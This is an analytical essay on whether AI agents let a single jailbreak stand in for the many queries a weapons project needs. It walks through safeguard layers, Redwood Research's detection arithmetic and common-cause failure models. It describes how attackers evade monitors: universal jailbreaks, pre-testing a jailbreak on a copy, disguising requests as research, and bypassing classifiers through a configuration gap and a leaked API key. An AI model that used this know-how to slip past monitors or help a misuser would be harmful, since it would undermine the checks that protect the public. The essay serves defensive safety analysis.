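# Can one jailbreak of an AI agent replace the many queries a weapons project needs?

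## What are an agent, a jailbreak and a weapons pathway?

Large language models are AI systems that take in text and produce text in reply. The strongest models have a good working knowledge of chemistry and biology, and the companies that host them try to keep users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Someone who wants that help has to get past the safeguards, and developers have been somewhat reassured by the idea that a weapons project would require doing so many times. The same models now also run as agents, which can carry out dozens or even hundreds of steps after a single instruction. Whether a project would still have to get past the safeguards many times depends on what one counts, so the units need careful definition.

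### The agent loop

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent broadly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these systems, quotes a shorter definition from Anthropic's Hannah Moran, "models using tools in a loop". The loop matters for misuse because the model can choose an action, have a tool carry it out, read the result and continue without needing a new instruction from a human at each step.

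Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program combines the user's instruction, a list of available tools and some background into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which returns control to the user. Bolin calls everything between the user's message and that final message a turn, and notes that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

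Suppose a teacher equipping a school laboratory asks an agent to compare three microscope suppliers and put the results in a spreadsheet. The model drafts a plan and requests a web search. It then opens the three suppliers' pages one after another, finds that the last page gives no delivery charge, and opens another page to get it. It writes the spreadsheet, reopens it to check the sums, and reports back. In total, the model runs eight times and uses a tool seven times. The teacher then asks it to drop the supplier that does not sell to schools, so the agent makes one edit and sends one more message.

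With a chatbot that has no tools, the teacher would have to fetch the information themselves. They might ask what to look for, paste in the three pages one at a time, paste in the delivery terms, ask for a table and then ask for the correction. The counts for this invented case are as follows.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human queries | 7 | 2 |
| Model calls | 7 | 10 |
| Tool uses | 0 | 8 |
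| Tasks | 1 | 1 |

A query here is one human message and the reply to it. A model call is one run of the model on an input. A task is all the work the user wants done, however many queries or calls it takes, and a trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool uses and results during the task. A session is one continuous conversation, which may include several queries. A large task can spread over several sessions or accounts. A chatbot makes one model call per query, so there was little reason to distinguish the two. With an agent, the same task takes fewer queries but as many model calls or more. Compression here means replacing many human queries with one instruction that the agent carries out in many steps.

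Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each human prompt to the company's coding agent, Claude Code, set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The analysis covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and a typical session had about four turns. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about five actions for novices and twelve for experts, and the gap appeared within every kind of work. When the analysis controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up a five-level scale of expertise went with about 9% more actions. The analysis covers only coding sessions with a person present and leaves out automated runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial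 share of activity. The same ratios may not hold for planning or purchasing.

Some turns also last much longer than the average. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents can work far longer under test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which security experts gave the company's flagship model an objective, the source code of a web browser and up to 64 subagents (further agents working under the main one), then supervised only for safety and validation. The model produced a working attack after 29 hours and took another 12 to adapt it to the browser's official release when told to, so about two instructions led to 41 hours of work.

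### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. In the Astra system card, OpenAI uses the word slightly more narrowly, for prompts that get around the model's own training to refuse. It runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the product's extra filters, so a prompt that succeeds in a test may still fail against the product.

Some jailbreaks work for only one question in one wording. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. It in effect gives the user a model with no safeguards. The paper bases its definition on what a non-expert would need. Non-experts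 cannot check the answers, so the method has to be reliable. They will get stuck at many different points, so it has to work on nearly all queries. They also need detailed answers, because general textbook knowledge will not get them through a technical procedure.

Researchers test whether a jailbreak meets this definition by counting the questions it answers. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, set them ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that answered all of them. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. At a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a similar contest with eight questions against a newer system, and in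 1,700 hours no attack got all eight answers at a comparable level of detail. This is a strong result, but it does not show that universal jailbreaks are impossible. Expert attackers working outside the contest found some for an earlier version of the newer system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested, though the expert time needed to find one has risen for some models and categories of request. AISI uses the term for techniques that work across a range of harmful categories, while Sharma and colleagues use it for techniques that work across one domain.

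A jailbreak may also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This difference is worrying because it suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

### Layers of safeguards

A company that hosts a model can put several safeguards between the model and its users. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without those safeguards. Anthropic gave this as a reason for guarding Claude Opus 4's weights when it launched the model under stricter protections called ASL-3. For a hosted model, the question is which unit each safeguard checks.

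Refusal training is a safeguard built into the model itself. Developers train the model on examples of declining harmful requests and on human judgements about which replies are better. The model can refuse at any call, so a long agent task gives it many chances to do so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in an issue brief on biological misuse that such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so a jailbreak can still reach it.

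Classifiers are separate models that score text in real time and can block it. In Sharma and colleagues' system, one classifier checks the input and another rescores the output at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop a reply partway through. Because an output can look harmless without the question that prompted it, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one over 226,000, which is roughly half the rate, though the counts are small.

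The compute a classifier uses matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a classifier that checks every model call runs many times in one task. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the current system adds about 1%. The current system uses less because it screens all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little compute, and it passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

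How much of an agent's work this kind of classifier can check depends on what the prompt contains. Codex sends the history with each new call, so a classifier that read the whole prompt at the fortieth call would also read the earlier thirty-nine. When the history grows too long for the model, however, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Both Anthropic teams tested their classifiers on questions and answers, so their results do not establish how well the classifiers would work on a long sequence of tool uses.

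A filter on the final message alone would miss unsafe steps the agent took earlier. In a survey of jailbreaks on agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a defence can suppress an unsafe final answer while the planning, memory and tool use that came before it remain unsafe. Their experiments used two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the largest systems. The reasoning still applies to those systems, because blocking an agent's final report does not undo an email it has already sent.

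Monitors review a conversation or trajectory, either live or afterwards. They can also follow an account over time, which the Frontier Model Forum expects to catch users who gather what they need through prompts that each pass the filters. For Astra, OpenAI added a live monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitor can pause a task for the user to review or, for customers who build on the model through its programming interface (API), stop it outright. OpenAI designed it mainly to catch a model that exceeds its authority, rather than a malicious user. Any monitor can review a trajectory only if someone can piece it together. Anthropic can do this for Claude Code, its own product, but has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

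Bans and identity checks apply to accounts and people. A ban ends every task on an account, but the same person may return under another name unless accounts are tied to identities. The Frontier Model Forum's brief lists user identity verification as a proposed or experimental measure and warns that stolen identities can defeat it. Developers already treat users differently. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

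| Layer | What it judges | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Each model call, with the history in the prompt | During the call |
| Input classifier | The text that goes into a call | Before the reply |
| Output classifier | The reply by itself | During the reply |
| Exchange classifier | The reply together with its conversation | During the reply |
| Monitor | A conversation, a trajectory or an account's history | During the task or after it |
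| Account ban | The account | After detection |
| Identity check | The person | Before access |

### The weapons pathway

A weapons pathway is the work needed to get from intending an attack to carrying it out. Its stages are roughly planning, acquiring materials and equipment, production, and delivery. OpenAI tests its safeguards against a more detailed "weaponization lifecycle", drawn from three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It keeps the details private because they could help an attacker.

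For an agent, the more important distinction is between desk work and physical work. Desk work is anything whose result is text or a file, such as reading, calculating, designing or filling in an order form. Planning is nearly all desk work. Acquisition starts as desk work and ends when a parcel arrives. Production and delivery are mostly physical, although the person doing them may return to desk work when questions come up. In biology, desk work can lead to physical work through an order to a company that makes DNA, which can check the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a critical chokepoint, but adds that the law did not require these checks when the Forum wrote its brief and that some suppliers don't do them. Automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers blur the distinction, because a customer can start physical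 work there by typing an order.

An agent can continue without a person only when a tool can return the result of its last step. If a web search fails, the model can read the error and try another search. If a bench experiment fails, a person has to notice, describe what happened and type it in as a new query. An agent can therefore reduce the number of queries much more easily for desk work than for bench work.

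Developers judge the danger by uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success, and they look for it across the whole pathway. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 measures at extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows, not at non-universal jailbreaks or single facts that anyone can look up. OpenAI is likewise less concerned about one response that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would likely need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps. With a chatbot, a person would have to send a query for each step. An agent can do some of the troubleshooting on its own, as the teacher's agent did when a delivery charge was missing, so one instruction might replace many queries.

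## Why would needing many queries protect the defender?

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, set out the many-queries argument in January 2024 in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They started from the premise that attackers could jailbreak the models of the time into doing almost anything, and that ten years of research into making AI systems resist such attacks had made only slow progress. They asked how a company could prevent a catastrophe even if its models never became much harder to jailbreak.

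The attackers they had in mind were a small team without top expertise that would get stuck on its own, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo perhaps did. A model would help the team by giving it a lot of advice that human experts would refuse to give. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, pictured many hours of advice rather than five minutes, so he assumed the team would need at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. He added that he is not a biosecurity expert and does not know whether this assumption is right.

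Under their plan, the company would remove biology from the training data of its main model and sell a separate version with that knowledge to users who need it, at perhaps five times the price. Those users would have to identify themselves, for instance with a passport. Several automated monitors would score each question and answer for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking. The monitors would use different models and training, and be given different amounts of the exchange, so that a trick that gets past one is less likely to get past the others. Human experts would then read the most suspicious exchanges. If they found evidence of bioterrorism or an attempted jailbreak, the company would permanently ban the user. It would also refer users to the FBI for suspected bioterrorism, and might sue them for an attempted jailbreak.

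Even quite poor monitors could work, because the user needs to get every query past them, while the company needs to catch only one.

### The arithmetic

Let d be the probability that the company detects any one misuse query, and let n be the number of queries the project needs. The user gets past one check with probability 1 − d. If the checks are independent, so that getting past one makes it no more likely that the user gets past the next, the user gets past all of them with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The company therefore catches the user before the project is finished with probability

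1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

In Redwood Research's worked case, the company can afford to have people read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries to its biology service. At that threshold, the monitors flag each misuse query from a competent attacker just 5% of the time. The project takes 100 queries, and the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The company would therefore catch half of such attackers by about their fourteenth query and about 99.4% of them by the hundredth.

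The same formula gives very different answers for shorter projects.

| Queries needed | Caught if d = 1% | Caught if d = 5% | Caught if d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This argument depends mostly on how many queries a misuser needs to make. To catch 99.4% of users over 30 queries, the company would need to detect about 16% of misuse queries rather than 5%. Over ten queries it would need to detect 40%, and for a single query, 99.4%.

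The 5% also has to include the chance that human readers recognise a misuse query after the monitors flag it. Suppose the service gets a million ordinary queries while one attacker sends 100. The monitors would pass the readers about 1,000 ordinary queries and about five of the attacker's, and the readers would have to recognise at least one of the five. If they recognised only half of the misuse queries they saw, d would fall to 2.5% and the chance of catching the attacker would fall to 92%. That is still high, which is why the proposal looked practical with the models of 2024. But the 5% was assumed rather than measured. If an attack got past the monitors 99% of the time, the chance of catching the attacker would fall to 63%.

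### Blocking and detection

There are two arguments that needing many queries protects the defender. In the detection version, which is Redwood Research's, the project fails if the company notices any one of the queries. In the blocking version, the project fails unless the attacker gets a useful answer to every query that matters. The arithmetic looks the same at first, since an attacker with a 95% chance of getting each answer has only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 in a row.

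An attacker can try again after a refusal. If half of all tries fail at random, getting 100 useful answers takes about 200 tries, which is tedious but does not stop the attacker. Blocking protects the company only if some answers stay out of reach however the attacker asks, or if the jailbreak stops working before the project is over. A ban is harder to get around by trying again, at least when an account is tied to a passport.

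Blocking helps detection because every retry gives the monitors another chance to catch the attacker. If each try has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker who never has to retry completes about 1 in 170 projects that need 100 queries each. If half of the undetected tries are blocked and must be repeated, the attacker completes about 1 in 22,000.

Redwood Research suggests that a company might automatically reject the most suspicious 2% of queries and have people read only the top 0.2%. The rejections would stop some misuse, but they would also show attackers which wordings fail and let them adjust. The proposal accepts this drawback as long as the company watches for users who keep adjusting and bans them. Training the model to refuse plays a minor role in the proposal.

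### What the argument assumes

This protection depends on the project needing many queries. Redwood Research acknowledges in a footnote that a model might help by occasionally giving a very good answer, in which case 1 to 30 queries could be dangerous. The model might supply an unusually good high-level idea, or point the user to the right source as a much better search engine would. Greenblatt thought that this probably doesn't help much, but called it a possible crux. With a 5% chance of catching each query, the company would miss about a fifth of 30-query projects and 60% of ten-query projects. The number of queries needed may also fall as models improve, since a model that outperformed human experts at some part of the work could do more of it in each answer.

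The number of queries that is dangerous also depends on the type of harm. For cybercrime, where the worry is that AI gives hackers cheap labour, the same proposal suggests that a company trying to keep damages below $100 million might only need to limit misuse to 100,000 queries or fewer. It could therefore tolerate a much less reliable system for cybercrime than for biology, where hundreds of queries might be too many.

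The checks must also be independent, or close to it. If one trick fools the monitors on every query, sending 100 queries is little riskier for the attacker than sending one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed testing for this by having teams of biology and AI experts try to get about 50 varied bioterrorism queries past the system. They said the company should trust the system only if those teams would very probably be caught. The testers would know the system's general design and could practise on a copy built from openly available models.

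The queries must also reach a check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The internal setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so d was effectively zero on those platforms and the number of queries made no difference.

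Anthropic later had a model search every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm. But the company concluded that other gaps were now more likely, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

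A ban must also keep the person out, and any help the person already has must not be enough. Some enforcement already exists. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company says that it disrupted the operations it describes and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts over biological research that could aid weapons development. But a ban cannot take back what a user has already obtained. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that the ban did not affect, because it also ran on models on the operators' own premises. A ban would not affect a finished plan on paper either. None of this applies to models that people can download and run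 themselves, which Redwood Research explicitly leaves out.

Finally, the company needs time to act. If a reviewer takes two days to reach a flagged query, an attacker who spreads 100 queries evenly over two months can send about three more in that time. An attacker who sends all 100 in an afternoon will have every answer before the reviewer looks. Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for review, which would help with a burst but would also interrupt some honest researchers.

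### Anthropic's version

Anthropic used similar reasoning when it designed its protections for Claude Opus 4. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company expects non-experts to need "substantial and persistent guidance", involving dozens of queries over weeks if not months. It developed this view with outside specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Because of this expectation, in May 2025 Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 measures at end-to-end workflows and universal jailbreaks.

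An attacker who needs dozens of queries rather than hundreds is harder to catch. With three dozen queries and a 5% detection rate, the company would catch 84% of attackers rather than 99.4%, and it would need to detect about 13% of misuse queries to get back to 99.4%. But this arithmetic describes Anthropic's protections only loosely, because they rely mainly on blocking. In May 2025 Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If an attacker needs steady help for weeks, a jailbreak that works for only a day will leave most of their questions unanswered.

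This makes the speed of repairs important. The May 2025 report says Anthropic could produce a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one or two hours, but deploying it might take days. Fixing a more basic weakness might take weeks or months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreaks since it launched the new classifiers. It had found some privately through paid testing, and those had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

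In 2025 Anthropic planned to review traffic afterwards with stronger classifiers, partly to find jailbreaks in use. By February 2026 it had given this review less priority because it had not found the results "actionable enough", though it still had staff looking for misuse and vendors searching for jailbreaks on sale. Because of this change, a reader cannot apply the 99.4% from the 2024 proposal to Anthropic's service.

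Anthropic later moved further towards blocking. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched that model with almost all biology queries blocked, because sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Such disguises lower d directly, because a reader who sees only a normal research question has no reason to ban anyone. Blocking nearly all biology queries avoids having to tell disguised queries from real research, but it also shuts out honest biologists.

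The February 2026 report repeats the estimate of dozens of queries. It also repeats the previous year's admission that non-experts might get meaningful help in a short period, for example by making a detailed plan in one session and then carrying it out without the model. Anthropic says it cannot take a confident view on whether this would work. It expects that people with months available would benefit far more from continuing advice, but has less confidence in its protections if that is wrong, though it notes that its classifiers also try to block short requests. A jailbreak might be available on one day in five or ten, and a single session could fit within that day.

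In a trial run by Anthropic, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Anthropic reports that those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those without it, so a model can improve a plan a great deal in two days. However, every participant made critical errors, which they would have to notice and correct later, with or without help. The trial tested only written plans, so it doesn't measure how many further queries a real project would take.

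### Many attackers

The 99.4% is for one attacker, but one success by any attacker is enough if the weapon could cause a pandemic. If 200 people tried independently, each with a 0.6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70%.

Redwood Research raises this objection, using the figure of more than 200 attempts, and replies that the company can act before the 200th. It could adopt a rule requiring it to shut down the biology service or make detection substantially more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models. If the attempts came one after another, the company would very probably catch the first four, and the chance that any of those four had got through would be only about 2%. If all 200 started together, the monitors would detect around ten on the first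 query alone.

If each project takes 100 queries, a modest improvement in detection would also be enough. Raising d from 5% to about 9.4% would reduce the chance that any of the 200 gets through from 70% to 1%. If each project took only ten queries, the company would need to detect about 63% of misuse queries to reach the same 1%.

The reply is good on its own terms, but it depends on a company being willing to close a service that customers pay for, and on investigators opening cases quickly enough for the count to be useful. Attackers who spread out across several companies might not trigger the rule at any of them. If they all use the same jailbreak, the company may catch none of the early attackers and so get no warning.

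### The price of a jailbreak

The need for a jailbreak may also do little to deter someone who plans to spend months on a weapon. Anthropic ran a public contest in which people tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people got answers to all eight, after an estimated 50 hours each on average and at least 33. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, so a 50-hour jailbreak would lengthen the project by a tenth, or about a week.

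The average leaves out the people who failed. Of 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Those who succeeded also had an automatic grader to rate their answers, which a real attacker would lack. On the sixth question, the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback, and the last question took at least three hours even after they had answered the other seven. A non-expert working alone might easily accept a convincing wrong answer and discover the mistake weeks later in the lab, if at all.

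Needing many rounds also makes detection more likely. If each of those 40 rounds had carried a 5% chance of a ban, an attacker would have had only about a 13% chance of completing them all. A company gets this benefit only if it looks for failed jailbreaks and acts on them, and attackers can reduce this risk by practising on another model first. Anthropic also cautions that the contest used earlier classifiers than those it deployed, and that different questions may be easier or harder to get answered. The contest is better evidence that most people fail than that success typically takes 50 hours.

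An attacker might not have to search for a jailbreak, since someone else could sell or publish one that works. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for such sales and had found no universal jailbreaks that way by February 2026. It says it cannot easily tell whether there were none or the firms had not got into the places where people trade them.

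## Does one successful jailbreak count as one success or as many?

An attacker who jailbreaks an agent may need only one successful instruction, but the agent may need a hundred model calls to carry it out, and the company can check each call. An agent therefore reduces how often the attacker has to type something, but not the number of chances to catch them, provided the company checks calls and not just instructions.

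Those chances may add little protection, however. A hundred checks protect no better than one if the trick that got the instruction past the first check also gets every later call past it. The 99.4% from the independent-query formula still applies if the outcome of each check is independent of the others. Redwood Research acknowledged that its plan would fail against a user who could jailbreak the main model and also consistently get past the monitors. It hoped that this would be very hard, because a user would have to experiment to find a method that worked on every monitor, and the company would probably ban them first.

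### Common-cause failure

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. They install a second pump in case the first one breaks, but a single cause can break both. They call this a common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes.

In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. Suppose each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if the first pump fails, an engineer should suspect that conditions are bad for pumps of this type and put the second pump's chance of failure above one in 100. In the worst case, the conditions stop either both pumps or neither, so the second pump adds no protection.

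The usual way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. The model splits a component's failure rate λ into a part from causes that affect it alone and a part λ(c) from causes that it shares with the other components. It then defines

β = λ(c) / λ,

which is the chance that any given failure is a shared one. The model assumes that a shared failure takes out every component at once.

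If β is 10% for the two pumps, shared causes stop both about one time in 1,000, and separate failures coincide about one time in 12,000. A double failure is therefore about eleven times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently. A third pump would eliminate nearly all the coinciding separate failures but leave the one-in-1,000 chance of a shared failure unchanged. Littlewood cites hardware data with β between 0.07 and 0.4, though he describes the data as scanty. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that nuclear risk assessments now mostly use more detailed models, which allow for a cause that disables some components but not others.

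If one attacker in five has a jailbreak that gets past every check, the company can catch at most 80% of attackers, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

Littlewood also asked whether making each component more reliable reduces shared failures by the same proportion as other failures, and found little hard evidence either way. If shared failures fall more slowly than others, they make up a growing share of those that remain. A company that trains its classifiers on every jailbreak it finds could, for example, remove most of the narrow jailbreaks, so an attacker who still succeeded would be more likely to have a universal one.

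The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which makes several components vulnerable to that cause. Here the root cause was a setting wrongly applied to some traffic, and the coupling factor was that blocking and logging both depended on that setting.

The Next Web describes another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's API. For about two weeks, they could reach models including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, with no biological classifiers to block requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Neither case required a jailbreak. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August disclosures, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that if someone claimed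 to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the classifiers rather than defeated them.

### When jailbreaks differ in quality

The beta-factor model treats each failure as either entirely shared or entirely separate. Jailbreaks probably vary more gradually, with some getting past nearly every check and others past only most of them. If a particular jailbreak has probability s of getting past any one check, someone using it gets past all n checks with probability sⁿ. The company doesn't know which jailbreak it faces, so it needs the average of sⁿ over the jailbreaks attackers might use.

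The Beta distribution, which is unrelated to the beta factor, is a convenient way to describe the spread of s. With parameters a and b, it gives s a probability density proportional to sᵃ⁻¹(1 − s)ᵇ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. The average of s is a/(a + b). Jailbreaks' values of s cluster around that average when a and b are large, and move towards 0 and 1 when a and b are small. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the same approach for a similar problem, in which a system runs several versions of a program and more than one fails at once.

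Write B(a, b) for the integral of sᵃ⁻¹(1 − s)ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. Dividing by it turns the expression into a proper probability density. Multiplying that density by sⁿ just raises the first exponent by n, so the average chance of getting past all n checks is

B(a + n, b) / B(a, b).

When n is large, this is close to a constant times n⁻ᵇ. With independent checks at a 5% catch rate, each further 100 steps multiplies the attacker's chance of getting through by about 0.006. With the Beta model, doubling the number of steps divides that chance by only about 2ᵇ, so when b is small it falls far more slowly than with independent checks.

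The three cases below all have an average catch rate of 5% per check. The values of a and b are illustrative, not measured. The last column gives the effective number of independent checks, which is how many independent 5% checks would catch the same share of attackers as the 100 actual checks.

| | Caught in 5 checks | In 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 | What 100 checks are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
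| Independent checks | 23% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| Moderate dependence (a = 19, b = 1) | 21% | 34% | 84% | 98% | 36 |
| Strong dependence (a = 0.95, b = 0.05) | 11% | 14% | 23% | 31% | 5 |

With moderate dependence, the formula simplifies to 19/(19 + n), so the attacker has a 19/119, or 16%, chance of getting past 100 checks. About one jailbreak in six has less than a 1% chance of being caught at each check, and most attackers who finish have one of these. With strong dependence, about 70% of jailbreaks get past at least 999 checks in 1,000, while about 4% are caught at more than half. A company that measured only the average catch rate would get 5% in every case.

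The correlation between any two checks is 1/(a + b + 1), which is only about 0.05 in the moderate case. That still raises the attacker's chance of finishing from 0.6% to 16%, because the correlation applies to every pair among 100 checks.

The reason is much the same as with the pumps. After an attacker has got past i checks, the chance that the next one catches them is b/(a + b + i). With strong dependence, this falls from 5% at the first check to 0.05% after 100, because an attacker who has got that far almost certainly has a jailbreak good enough to get past the later checks too.

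Attackers can also select a good jailbreak before they start. Suppose someone tests jailbreaks on a copy of the service, keeps only one that gets past 20 checks there, and it works equally well on the real service. The company's chance of catching them over the next 100 checks then falls from 84% to 72% if the checks are moderately dependent, and from 23% to about 8% if they are strongly dependent. If the checks were independent, testing beforehand would not change that chance.

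The Beta distribution was chosen for convenience, and a different distribution would give different percentages. The results over long tasks depend on how many jailbreaks have s very close to 1, which is the hardest part of the distribution to measure. But any spread in s makes 100 checks less protective than the independent formula implies. Littlewood proves this for two components, where the chance that both fail is the variance plus the square of the average.

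### The same weakness in ordinary chat

None of this requires an agent. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in its domain, so its success on one is good evidence that it will work on the next. Someone using a chatbot can use the same jailbreak on 100 different questions, and the 100 checks they face are far from independent. The research disguises that Anthropic warns about can also hide the purpose of a whole project, whether a person or an agent does the intermediate steps.

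A fair comparison therefore sets an agent against a chatbot user with a universal jailbreak, not one who must get past the checks separately for each of 100 queries. Suppose a project takes 100 queries in chat but only five instructions to an agent, and the company checks only what the human types. If the checks are independent, switching to the agent cuts the share of attackers the company catches from 99.4% to 23%. If the checks are strongly dependent, the share falls from 23% to 11%. That is still a real loss, but it is smaller than the loss the universal jailbreak already causes in chat, where the share caught drops from 99.4% to 23%.

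If the company checks all 100 of the agent's calls, and a given jailbreak works as well on them as in chat, compression doesn't lower the share caught in any of the three cases. If the agent makes more calls than a person would have sent queries, the extra checks catch little more when dependence is strong. Going from 100 calls to 200 raises the share caught from 23% to 26%.

Agents could still make the dependence itself worse. A person who types 100 questions has to word each one, and some may be careless or fit the jailbreak badly. An agent words its later steps itself, and the original instruction may stay in its prompt throughout, so the same jailbreak may work for all of those steps. But a jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions may not get it to run code or place an order, and an agent may have to do all three. Only tests can show how long a jailbreak keeps working during a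 real task.

An agent's speed removes another source of independence. Someone who works with a chatbot for weeks may have to get past several versions of the classifiers, because the company keeps changing them. Suppose 100 steps are spread evenly over ten versions, and each new version gives the jailbreak an independent chance of failing. With strong dependence among steps that face the same version, the company would catch 77% of attackers instead of 23%. An agent that finishes in an afternoon probably faces only one version.

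The 77% is optimistic, because an updated classifier is likely to keep many of its old weaknesses. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that many of the universal jailbreaks found by testers exploited overlapping weaknesses. The company finds this somewhat reassuring, since fixing a known jailbreak may also stop others that nobody has reported. That seems right, but until the company fixes a shared weakness, several different jailbreaks can exploit it at every step of a task, and an agent may finish the task before the fix arrives.

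### What would make the checks independent

Rausand and Lundteigen list the usual coupling factors in engineering, including shared design, software, procedures, staff and location. They recommend separating components and making them different. AI safeguards would be coupled in the same way if their checks used the same underlying model, learned from the same examples, read the same text or depended on the same setting.

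Suppose one monitor checks each of an agent's 100 calls, and its results are so strongly correlated across calls that it catches 23% of attackers. If it checked 400 calls, it would catch only 28%. Four monitors with unrelated weaknesses, each checking the original 100 calls, would catch 65%. Both arrangements make 400 checks with the same 5% average catch rate, so the gain comes entirely from using different monitors. The four monitors would also raise false alarms on different honest users, and the company would have to pay people to review those alarms.

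Besides giving its monitors different models and training, a company could vary what they read, as Redwood Research suggested. Some could see only the question or only the answer. The system could also randomly leave out or paraphrase parts of the text before a monitor reads it, which makes it harder to write a jailbreak that reliably fools the monitor. But a monitor with less information is worse at its ordinary job. To save money, the company might run a random selection of the monitors on each exchange, so an attacker wouldn't know which ones they had to fool.

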